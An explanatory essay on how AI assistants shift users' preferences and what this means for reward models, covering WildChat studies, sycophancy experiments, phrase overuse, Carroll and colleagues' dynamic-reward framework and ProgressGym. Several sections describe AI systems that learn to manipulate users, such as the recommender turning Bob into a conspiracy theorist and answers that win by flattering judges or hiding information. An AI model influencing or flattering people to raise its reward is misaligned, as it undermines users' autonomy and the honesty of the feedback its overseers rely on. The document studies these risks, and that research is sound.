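Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised all the opinions and sent the summary back to the 100 copies, which then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, the opinions varied at first but converged near one end of the scale.

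The set-up makes convergence likely. All the agents are copies of one model, the researchers told them to consult a supposed expert, and they never receive new evidence about the topic. Qiu and colleagues plan simulations that include new evidence. The existing simulations show how a population could lock in under these conditions, but they don't establish that people behave like the agents.

#### The evidence from WildChat

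To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 chatbot conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts in users' messages, where 0 means the concepts are identical and 1 means they are unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

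They tested whether diversity fell over time and whether it began to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. Over time, diversity on value-laden subjects fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among people talking to GPT-3.5. The evidence on version switches was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which they had data, although one of those results didn't hold up on most other measures.

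A sudden change at a version update is better evidence of the system's influence than a slow decline, because most other influences change gradually. It could still have another cause, such as the new version attracting different kinds of work. The researchers therefore followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves. All six measures of diversity fell after version updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (P = 0.07).

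Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as partial support and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The evidence also concerns what people typed, which is only an indirect sign of what they believe and an even less direct sign of which answers they prefer. Someone who uses a chatbot for fewer subjects hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them. For reward modelling, the study is mainly useful as a warning about coverage, because if users ask about fewer subjects, a developer who draws prompts from real conversations will collect judgements on fewer subjects.

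### What several weeks with an assistant do

Randomised experiments give more direct evidence that assistants change what people want, though most of it concerns emotional conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, so these experiments can't show how long the change lasts.

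*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers a longer period. For three weeks, participants discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that flattered them, a neutral one or one that challenged them, while a control group used no AI. It mainly found that flattery changed how people felt about dealing with one another. If a developer asked these participants to compare answers, their standard for a supportive reply would also have changed during the trial.

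Other evidence suggests that people tire of what they first liked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user. Averaged over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, and they liked moderate versions best. But the appeal declined with exposure, an effect called habituation. The paper concludes that the short-term preferences typically used for training systematically overestimate people's long-run approval of this behaviour.

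Most preference records come from people who have just read an answer for the first time. A reward model trained on these records can predict first impressions accurately and still be wrong about how the same people will feel after a month. For regular users, the data would already be out of date on the day they were collected.

Exposure can also increase attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a new one over a month. The gap between their ratings of the two closed within the month on 16 of 22 measures, including engagement, in some cases after as few as four conversations. People who already keep an AI companion may be unusually ready to warm to another. Still, the study suggests that habituation isn't universal, and that a developer would need to measure it separately for each kind of behaviour and user.

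### Phrases that wear out

Readers can tire of wording in the same way. Suppose that a certain phrase adds 0.2 points to an answer the first time a reader meets it, and that this effect falls by 0.05 with each further encounter. The fifth encounter adds nothing, the ninth subtracts 0.2 points, and the total over all nine is zero. Every later encounter is a loss. But a judge who compares two short answers meets the phrase only once, so the preference data contains a gain of 0.2 each time. The reward model can't represent the decline because it has no information about what the reader has seen before.

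The best-documented recent case is the phrase "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* compares 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, many of which were probably written with a language model's help. The phrase was about seven times as frequent in 2026. It appeared in 36% of the 2019 papers and 94% of the 2026 papers, which used it eight times on average.

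The two annotators, both authors of the paper, did not know which year each use came from. At least one of them found 1.7% of the 2019 uses annoying, and 17.9% of the uses in a random sample from 2026. To estimate how many papers contain an annoying use, the researchers assumed that each use annoys with probability p, whatever the others do, so that a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

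1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaged over all papers, this gives 1.1% for 2019 and 63.4% for 2026. These are estimates from a sample of uses, and they count a paper if either reader would have been annoyed. For each reader separately, the 2026 figures are 51.1% and 42.1%. Of the 116 uses in the random 2026 sample that annoyed at least one reader, only 13 annoyed both.

Most of the rise comes from how recent papers use the phrase, not how often they repeat it. The annoying uses tend to praise one option and disparage the other, or to disclaim a stronger statement that nobody had made. If the 2026 papers had used the phrase eight times each, but each use had been no more likely to annoy than in 2019, only about 13% of papers would contain an annoying one. The readers also judged old and new uses in the same shuffled list, so if they had just grown tired of the phrase, the 2019 uses should have annoyed them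 too.

Satiation may still add to the annoyance. One reader felt more and more irritated as the labelling went on, but their rate of "annoying" labels stayed level. The paper leaves open whether annoyance grows with exposure.

#### Whether human feedback caused the overuse

People who judge answers seem to reward the phrase slightly. The same study estimated how much the phrase raised an answer's odds of winning in four public preference datasets, after allowing for length. It raised the odds by 24% and 37% in the two datasets with human judges. With AI judges, it raised them by 9% in one dataset and made no difference in the other, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

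Training can make a model use a phrase much more often even when people only slightly prefer answers that contain it. If a phrase raises an answer's odds of winning by 24% and the reward model learns exactly that, training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.25) multiplies the odds that the policy uses it by 1.24⁴, or about 2.4. An assistant that used the phrase in 5% of its answers would then use it in about 11%.

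The researchers also used four open reward models to score sentences from real papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. All four scored the sentence higher with the clause. Much of the gain came from the extra length, but the original sentence still scored higher than one with a neutral clause of the same length. For three of the four models, the gain was larger for the clauses that had annoyed one of the two readers.

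The evidence against the explanation comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Researchers had each copy write papers, and the phrase was no more common after preference tuning than before it. The test was small, and the copies rarely used the phrase at any stage. Recent commercial models use the phrase heavily, but nobody outside the companies can inspect their preference data. Preference tuning may have caused the heavy use in those models.

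*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested Llama models and found results consistent with RLHF contributing to the overuse of certain words, such as "delve". It suggests that rushed judges may rely on particular words because checking the content takes longer. However, its experiments also suggested that judges treat "delve" differently from the other overused words, perhaps because the public had already noticed it. Almost all of the 21 words it studied were becoming more common before ChatGPT came out, so language models may have sped up an existing trend.

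Writers also seem to avoid a model's habits once they notice them, while picking up others without noticing. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research showing that the use of "delve" and "intricate" in scientific abstracts fell sharply after researchers pointed them out as signs of ChatGPT, while more ordinary academic words that ChatGPT favours kept spreading.

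#### Readers who still prefer the edited text

People can prefer each edited passage they read and still be annoyed by a habit that recurs across many papers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 language-processing researchers pairs of passages, one from a paper published before ChatGPT and the other a version that GPT-3.5 had been asked to improve. The raters tended to find the edited version clearer and more exciting. They found it slightly more authentic, and the difference in trustworthiness was not significant (P = 0.054). Yet the five raters whom Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI-assisted writing.

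The two studies asked different questions about different models. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2026, and in the other study even its successor, GPT-4o, used "rather than" no more often than human authors had in 2019. Miletić and Falk also used single paragraphs, in which a reader sees each habit once or twice. They found that people like the edits, using a method close to the one that produces preference data. A developer who collected the same comparisons would train the assistant to make more such edits, and the data would not show that the raters generally dislike the result.

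### Three effects on the reward signal

An assistant's influence on its users can damage the reward signal in opposite ways, and the remedies conflict. Suppose that 73% of people in 2023 preferred the long, formatted answer of the two responses to the sleep question.

In one case, people come to expect the assistant's style. By 2026, 85% of regular users choose the long answer, compared with 73% of people who never used the assistant. A reward model retrained on these influenced choices raises the gap between the answers from 1 point to 1.7. The assistant then writes long answers even more often, which gives the next group of judges more reason to expect them. The reward model would do well on every accuracy test because it correctly predicts what users now choose.

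In another case, people get tired of the style, and only 40% still choose the long answer. Old data don't reflect this change, so the assistant keeps producing answers in a style that most users are tired of. New judgements correct the error if they come from people who have used the assistant regularly. People who rarely use it would still prefer the long answer, and an AI judge that compares each pair afresh doesn't tire of the style.

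Both effects can happen at once. If half of the users grow attached to the long answer and choose it 85% of the time, while the other half tire of it and choose it 40% of the time, the new votes split 62.5% to 37.5% in its favor, which looks to the developer like a mild drift. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.25), retraining reduces the assistant's use of the long answer from 98% to 89%, which barely helps the half who are tired of it. A single score per answer averages the influenced taste and the reaction against it. Both effects can also occur in one person, who may come to depend on an assistant's layout while growing irritated by its phrases.

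| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt the system's style | Record the taste from before the influence | Record the influenced taste and reinforce it |
| People turn against the system's style | Miss the reaction | Record it, if the judges are regular users |
| Some adopt it and some turn against it | Miss both changes | Average them into what looks like a small drift |

The vote share alone can't distinguish these cases, and neither can fresh user ratings used as a training signal. Developers would also need to know how much each judge had used the assistant. The clearest test would be to give randomly chosen groups different versions of it for some weeks, then have everyone judge the same pairs. The difference between the groups' judgments would estimate the induced shift, much as Carroll and colleagues' random recommender does in simulation.

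Comparing users with people who have never used an assistant is a weaker test, and it gets harder as assistants spread. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* points out that the models are arguably already influencing the language of people who don't use them, because those people read text the models wrote.

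## Which moment's preferences should count

A developer who refreshes a reward model assumes that the newest judgements are the right ones to follow, but they may not be. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't honour both requests, and following the newer one defeats the purpose of the first.

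The problem gets worse if the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant would learn to soothe her. Alice would end up content with a result that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

### A judge who can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

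This description leaves no room for the judge to change. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how a person would judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in
- a set A of actions that the system can take
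- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a turns state s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′
- a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state

The transition rule covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change how the person judges later actions. Each reward function can also score any step, including steps that happened while the person was in a different state. For example, someone who has become a conspiracy theorist has opinions about what the AI should have shown him before he became one.

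R_θ is the reward function a good reward-learning method would produce for a person in state θ. Reward models fitted in 2023 and 2026 therefore estimate R_θ for two different states. If no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone must then decide which state's scores to add up before a best policy can be calculated.

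### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score these actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
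| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over ten steps, an AI that leaves Bob alone collects 100 points. An AI that shows him conspiracy content every time gets −100 from natural Bob at the first step and +100 from influenced Bob at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Influencing him scores higher once the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Over three steps, it earns 100 points, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

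The result doesn't depend much on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward per step after the change is higher by any fixed margin than the best available without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

The developer could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he started in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone, since showing him conspiracy content would lose 1,000 points over ten steps. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If some chance event returned him to his natural state, the AI would turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, because only his initial preferences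 count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Lock-in can also work by keeping people from discovering things they would enjoy. In a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, a player starts out caring only about delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward would stop them from ever handling an onion, because they might come to like it.

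### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and θ₀, θ_t and θ_H are the person's states at the start, at step t and at the end. Bob starts in his natural state, and the AI plans at least three steps ahead unless the objective rules out planning.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | What it does with Bob | Main weakness |
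|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(t; θ_t) | Influences him | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Sum of R(t; θ_H) | Influences him | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(t; θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Sum of R(t; θ), averaged over the states he would be in without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course |
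| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R(t; θ_t), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θ_t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(t; θ*) for one chosen state θ* | Depends on the chosen Bob | Someone has to choose θ* |
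| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable self rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Final reward, which scores an experience by the person's preferences at the end, is reasonable because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. But it rewards the AI for influencing those preferences, even if the AI takes only one action. Once influenced, Bob gives the conspiracy content 100 points in hindsight, whereas without influence he would have given inaction 10.

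Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. A myopic system doesn't influence natural Bob because doing so loses 100 points now and later rewards don't count. But people like clickbait at first, and it gradually makes them disillusioned with the site's recommendations. A myopic recommender shows it to every user who isn't yet disillusioned, whereas one that plans further ahead mostly shows them news. Carroll and colleagues cite the clickbait problem as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

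The paper proposes ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if each self the person could become expects at least as much total reward from it as from inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. A tutor who teaches something the pupil wants to know now and will be glad to know later passes easily. Conspiracy content fails because natural Bob expects less reward from it than from inaction.

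In the paper's five small examples, constrained real-time reward always leads to inaction or its equivalent, and ParetoUD does so in four. In the fifth, ParetoUD has the AI make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, a result Carroll and colleagues found hard to judge. They conclude that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often forbids acting. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people manage, without any theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

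The argument that real-time reward is right to influence Bob, because nine good steps outweigh one bad one, assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Reward models can't establish that, because the size of a Bradley-Terry score gap depends on how consistently someone chooses. A fanatic who always picks the same side gets larger gaps than a thoughtful person who wavers, so adding their scores together would favour the fanatic. Asking each Bob to state the strength of his preference doesn't help, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because each could keep raising his numbers to outvote the other.

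The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The objectives would agree on many everyday questions. For example, if regular use of an assistant raises the share of people who prefer the long answer about sleep from 73% to 85%, most people would rank it first both before and after. The choice of objective matters when a ranking reverses, or when the assistant can gain from reversing it.

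### Reward models trained once and reward models refreshed

Ordinary preference tuning fits a different objective at each of two time scales. Within one exchange, Carroll and colleagues liken it to final reward, because the judge chooses after reading the finished answers and only that opinion counts. An answer can win by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or hiding information, and they suggest that this helps explain why language models become sycophantic. Across exchanges, they also list it under myopic reward, because training usually scores one answer at a time and ignores what follows.

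A reward model that is trained once and used for several years most resembles the "initial reward" approach, which judges later outcomes by the preferences a person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a reward model on the preferences of Charlie, a therapy chatbot user, while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations. The chatbot would encourage those thoughts even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

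The problem is worse for a general assistant than for Charlie's chatbot, because its reward model learned from other people's judgements, whereas initial reward at least uses the user's own earlier judgement. For someone who first opens the assistant in 2026, a reward model from 2023 works more like privileged reward, with a contractor from 2023 as the privileged judge.

A reward model that the developer refreshes every few months is closest to a series of myopic objectives. Each round trains the policy to satisfy people's current preferences, regardless of how they will judge the results later. The assistant does nothing with natural Bob but shows influenced Bob more conspiracy content. If influenced Bob recovers by chance, the next refresh records his new opinion and the assistant leaves him alone, whereas a reward model frozen earlier would lead it to influence him again. This is a good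 argument for refreshing, but a refresh can't help Bob while he remains influenced, because he'll ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining in general.

A refreshed system can also drift towards real-time reward without anyone planning it. Suppose a company repeatedly releases several versions of its assistant and keeps the one whose users approve most over the next six months. If one version happens to make its users easier to please, it will tend to be kept, so this process selects for the same influence that a long-horizon AI would have learned.

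### Good and bad reasons for a changed mind

Many people would say that a person's newest preferences should count if they come from thinking again or learning something, and not if they come from tiredness or manipulation. But the choices themselves may look identical in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only these must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana and unhappy for the recommender to influence Bob.

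The penalty from the 2022 recommender study has this problem because it adds the real-time, initial and natural-shifts scores together. Over ten steps, influence scores 800 − 1,000 − 1,000 = −1,200, and inaction scores 300. The penalty protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. That may be right, since she might reasonably not want an AI to bother her when she's tired.

#### The kidney decisions

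The kidney study shows how hard it is to find the cause of a real change. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if mental fatigue made some participants rely more on a single fact, a developer should probably use the earlier choices, made while participants were still weighing everything. But people often work out what they think by making decisions, and they may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they learn, in which case the later choices are better.

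Participants whose priorities kept shifting might not have settled on a view yet, in which case a developer should show them more cases and wait. Or they might think that such serious decisions deserve a complicated judgement each time, and a developer could then use their current choices and show them where they had contradicted themselves. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even a long record of choices may not reveal which explanation is right, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

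#### New information and satiation

Some apparent changes in preference are better described as changes in belief, as when someone rates advice lower after trying it. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to treat these as changes in the person's reward function, and suggest that a developer could score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This would also remove the incentive to deceive, because misleading the judge would no longer raise an answer's score.

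Satiation can look like a change in preference. Someone who refuses a second breakfast hasn't stopped liking breakfast, and a reader who is tired of bullet points may have the same taste as ever, including a taste for variety. A developer who records this as a new preference might remove bullet points for everyone, including people who have just started using the assistant. It would be better to account for what each reader has already seen.

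#### Who decides which changes count

One possible test is whether the person endorses how their mind changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their formalism can't express this directly, because its reward functions score steps rather than changes from one reward function to another, and they suggest extending it. But endorsement isn't enough, since Bob, once influenced, may believe that the content showed him the truth. A developer would also have to look at the process, such as whether Bob saw the evidence against the theories and could easily have stopped watching. The developer can do this without deciding whether a theory is true.

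Such tests could give developers an excuse to discard votes they dislike. A company whose users have grown impatient with refusals, for example, could blame the change on fatigue or bad influence. Developers can reduce this risk by setting the criteria before seeing the votes and applying them to changes in either direction. A rule that excludes votes after a judge's fiftieth comparison because of fatigue would exclude them whichever answer the judge preferred.

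### The poet who would hate poetry

Even when a change in preferences is legitimate, it can still be unclear which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike being one.

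If the assistant maximizes initial reward, it pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because that is what he wants before he becomes a poet. If it maximizes real-time reward, it leaves him alone, because as a poet he would score every step at −10. If it maximizes final reward, it keeps him writing until the last step and then has him stop. Once he is no longer a poet, his old ambition returns, and he approves of the years he spent writing even though he disliked them at the time.

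Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. One reply is that Derek allowed for this, because he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness. People make similar choices when they train for a marathon or care for a sick parent, and a good friend wouldn't talk them out of it whenever they were miserable. But Derek may not have allowed for ceasing to want the life at all. He also has evidence from living as a poet that he lacked before. His later judgement therefore seems the better guide to whether he should continue, though his earlier one is a good reason for the assistant to help him try.

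This suggests that a commitment should last long enough for the person to test it, but not indefinitely. Alice's assistant, for example, could refuse the fast food tonight, as she had asked, and let her cancel the arrangement after a day's wait. Many people want this kind of help, and a reward model fitted only to Alice's latest request would not provide it.

### Value lock-in as a moral objection

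Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) raised the concern in *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* that a model trained on the language of a particular time may entrench that time's norms after society has moved on. Writers on the long-term future call this value lock-in. It is a broader worry than an assistant serving one person badly. It is also a moral objection, because the people who share the norms may be wrong and yet have no complaint about the assistant.

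Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the objection to preference tuning in *ProgressGym*. They argue that today's preference data contain the judges' moral blind spots, and that assistants used by millions of people may reinforce them. Societies have corrected such errors through moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery. Suppose a company had tuned an assistant on the judgements of a society that accepted slavery. If the reward model were never updated, the assistant would go on defending slavery indefinitely. If it were regularly updated with new judgements, the assistant would stop only after most of the judges had changed their minds, and until then it would keep repeating their view back to them.

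The objection applies to reward models updated with newer votes as well as to those frozen on old ones. It is weaker if preference data carry few moral opinions, as the findings of Bhatia and colleagues suggest. But a model can absorb a period's norms from its other training text, and preference tuning on such data would leave those norms in place.

### Modelling the direction of moral change

ProgressGym is a set of data, models and tests for developers who want an assistant to anticipate moral change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of historical text dating from 1221 to 2022. They further trained Llama 3 models on each century's text separately, to produce stand-ins for the people of nine centuries. To measure a model's values, they gave it 5,104 questions based on moral dilemmas and surveys of values and worldviews, and summarised its answers as a list of 19 numbers. They compared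 two models by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

In each round, an AI learns from a stand-in for the people of one century, which chooses between pairs of answers. The PG-Follow test measures how close the AI's values are to those of the current century. PG-Predict measures how close they are to those of all the centuries, giving later ones more weight. PG-Coevolve also trains the stand-in on the AI's answers, to simulate the AI's influence on people, and then measures how far the stand-in has moved along the historical path.

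The simplest method, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong alignment, retrains the AI on the newest choices in every round. This is a refresh. Their alternative, extrapolative alignment, trains it on a forecast of future choices. In the linear version, a choice of answer A counts as +1, a choice of B counts as −1, and

forecast = 2 × latest choice − previous choice

If the stand-in chose A in the previous century and B in this one, the forecast is −3, and the method adds B's win to the training data three times. If it chose B both times, the forecast is −1, and the method adds the win once. A more complex version fits a curve to the choices from the last three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

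The table gives the scores when the researchers used DPO and built each round on the previous round's model.

| Method | PG-Follow (out of 8) | PG-Predict (out of 45) | PG-Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Linear forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did slightly worse than refreshing on the test designed to reward foresight, and the curved forecast did better only on PG-Coevolve. With RLHF, by contrast, the curved forecast beat refreshing on the first two tests, but on PG-Coevolve both kinds of forecast damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

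The researchers also doubt how well their models represent the past. On some measures, such as basic moral foundations, the models for all nine centuries give similar answers. Basic morality may have been stable, as the paper suggests, or each model may still have mostly modern values from its original training. One sample answer points to the second explanation. Asked how God relates to the king, the 13th-century model answered that in many monarchies people consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. The historical texts are also almost entirely in English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century, so an apparent change in values may reflect a change in which books survived.

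The scores for PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give more credit for resembling later centuries, so any later change counts as progress. If one century had become crueller than the one before, an AI that anticipated the cruelty would have scored well. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as neutral about values because it doesn't specify which direction is better.

Linear forecasting would also be risky on the time scale of real refreshes. It gives a pair whose verdict has just flipped three times the weight of a settled pair, even if the flip happened by chance. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large, the forecast has five times the variance of the latest choice alone. Flips over centuries may well reflect real trends, but many flips over a few months would be noise, given how often people in the kidney study contradicted themselves within days.

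Moral progress has often depended on new ideas, and Qiu and colleagues recognise that extending old trends can't produce them. They suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead. More modestly, their project gives researchers a way to test whether a tuning method slows moral change. Running PG-Coevolve without any AI would help with this, because the published scores don't show how far the stand-ins for people would have moved on their own.

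### Considered judgement and written principles

Another response is that an assistant shouldn't aim at recorded preferences, whatever their date. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), who distinguishes several other targets, including what people would prefer if they were well informed, what is good for them, and moral values.

One version of this view counts people's considered judgement, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar target for advanced AI in 2004, and some moral philosophers have long appealed to an ideal observer who is informed, calm and impartial. This view gives a reason to discount preferences shaped by fatigue or manipulation. In the DR-MDP, it corresponds to privileged reward, with the ideal judge as θ*. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach this ideal state,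 so nobody can collect its judgements, and that correcting ordinary choices for every human bias seems impossible in general.

The best reply is that a developer needs better judgements, not perfect ones. The developer can ask rested people, let them check the facts, and ask them again after they have used the answer. These judgements cost more than quick comparisons and still reflect preferences at a particular time, but they remove some of the reasons a newer choice can be worse than an older one.

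Written principles are more stable than preference votes because they don't change when an assistant influences its users. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, so people don't have to compare every pair. If the developer publishes the list, people also have a text to criticise, with a date and an author for each revision, which they don't get when votes drift from one batch to the next.

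Someone has to write a model's principles at a particular time, and a list that nobody revises would lock in its authors' values just as a frozen reward model locks in its judges' values. The model that applies the list also learned what words like "harmful" and "respectful" mean from people's writing and judgements, so past preferences still affect how it interprets the list. And developers collect comparisons because people find it hard to write down what makes an answer pleasant to read.

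Principles may therefore work best as limits on what a refresh can change. A developer could let new votes change length and layout freely, but require recorded reasons before accepting a shift in judgments on moral or medical questions. Flattery would be hard to place under this rule because it seems like a matter of tone, which new votes could change freely, but it can also change what users want.

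## Learning from judgements that carry a date

A developer who wants to serve people's current preferences must choose what to do with old votes. Discarding them wastes most of the data, and judges from different years probably agree about most pairs. But if old votes outnumber new ones, training on both equally can teach the model outdated preferences. Some researchers give old votes less weight in training. Others leave the trained model unchanged and try to adapt its behaviour to each user's latest choices.

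### Votes that lose weight with age

Son and colleagues presented the main method of the first kind, non-stationary DPO, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the score also depends on the period t when the judge chose:

P(A chosen over B in period t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

The votes come from periods 1 to T − 1, and T is the present. Fitting a separate score for every period would spread the data thinly, so the method fits only the present score. Every vote counts towards it, but older votes count less:

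loss = −sum over all records of γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T))

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. A vote from the latest period has weight 1, a vote from the period before has weight γ, a vote from the period before that has weight γ², and so on. The developer then trains the policy directly, as in ordinary DPO, which is the special case γ = 1. The only extra information needed is the date of each record.

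With γ = 0.95, a vote loses half its weight in about 13.5 periods and 99% of it in 90. Whether that is enough to reverse the learned preference depends on how much old data there is. In the earlier example, 70% of the old judges and 40% of the new ones chose style A. If old votes make up a share w of the total weight, the learned rate for A is 0.7w + 0.4(1 − w), which falls below 50% only when w is less than one third. In a pool where 80% of the votes are old, each old vote must therefore count for less than an eighth of a new one. That takes three halvings, so at γ = 0.95 the old batch would have to be about 41 periods older than the new one.

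Discounting older votes shortens the delay when votes arrive steadily. If preferences suddenly reverse two years into collection, discounting with monthly periods and γ = 0.95 cuts the delay from four years to 18 months. With weekly periods and the same γ, the delay is about five months, so the effect of γ depends on the length of the period.

Discounting old votes faster leaves less data to learn from. Over a long history, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 periods' worth of votes at γ = 0.95 and about three at γ = 0.7. A model trained with γ = 0.7 would follow the reversal within four periods, but it would also follow one month of unusual voting.

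Discounting older judgements gives a model a better starting point at release, but the model still goes out of date. Son and colleagues note that a fixed model continues to serve people according to their past preferences.

### How fast to forget

The right γ depends on how much preferences move. For their mathematical analysis, Son and colleagues describe the best policy in each period by a list of d numbers, the weights it gives to d features of an answer. The drift budget B_T is an upper limit on the total distance that this list travels:

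‖w₂ − w₁‖ + ‖w₃ − w₂‖ + … + ‖w_T − w_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

One large jump and a slow drift of the same total length use the same budget, so the developer doesn't need to know which kind of change occurred. The recommended setting is

γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT))

The choice of γ trades off two errors. Individual votes are noisy, and a γ closer to 1 averages out more of the noise by drawing on more votes. But it also gives more weight to older votes, which may no longer match current tastes. If the budget is zero, the formula gives γ = 1 and old votes keep their full weight. Quadrupling the budget doubles 1 − γ.

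In one of the paper's simulations, with eight features and 100 periods of votes, the best weights move along a quarter circle about 3.14 units long. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.94 for this case, so a vote loses half its weight in about 11 periods.

With this γ, Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the average reward, by present-day scores, that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for the present. With n records, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of the order

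d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

The bound doubles when drift quadruples, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many records. Methods that assume fixed preferences need only four times as many records to halve their bound, if preferences really are fixed.

If tastes keep changing at a constant rate, the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The proof assumes a roughly constant number of votes per period, so n grows in proportion to time. The total drift B_T also grows in proportion to time, so √B_T grows faster than n^(1/4). The bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √n, for example because people's tastes change once and then stay the same.

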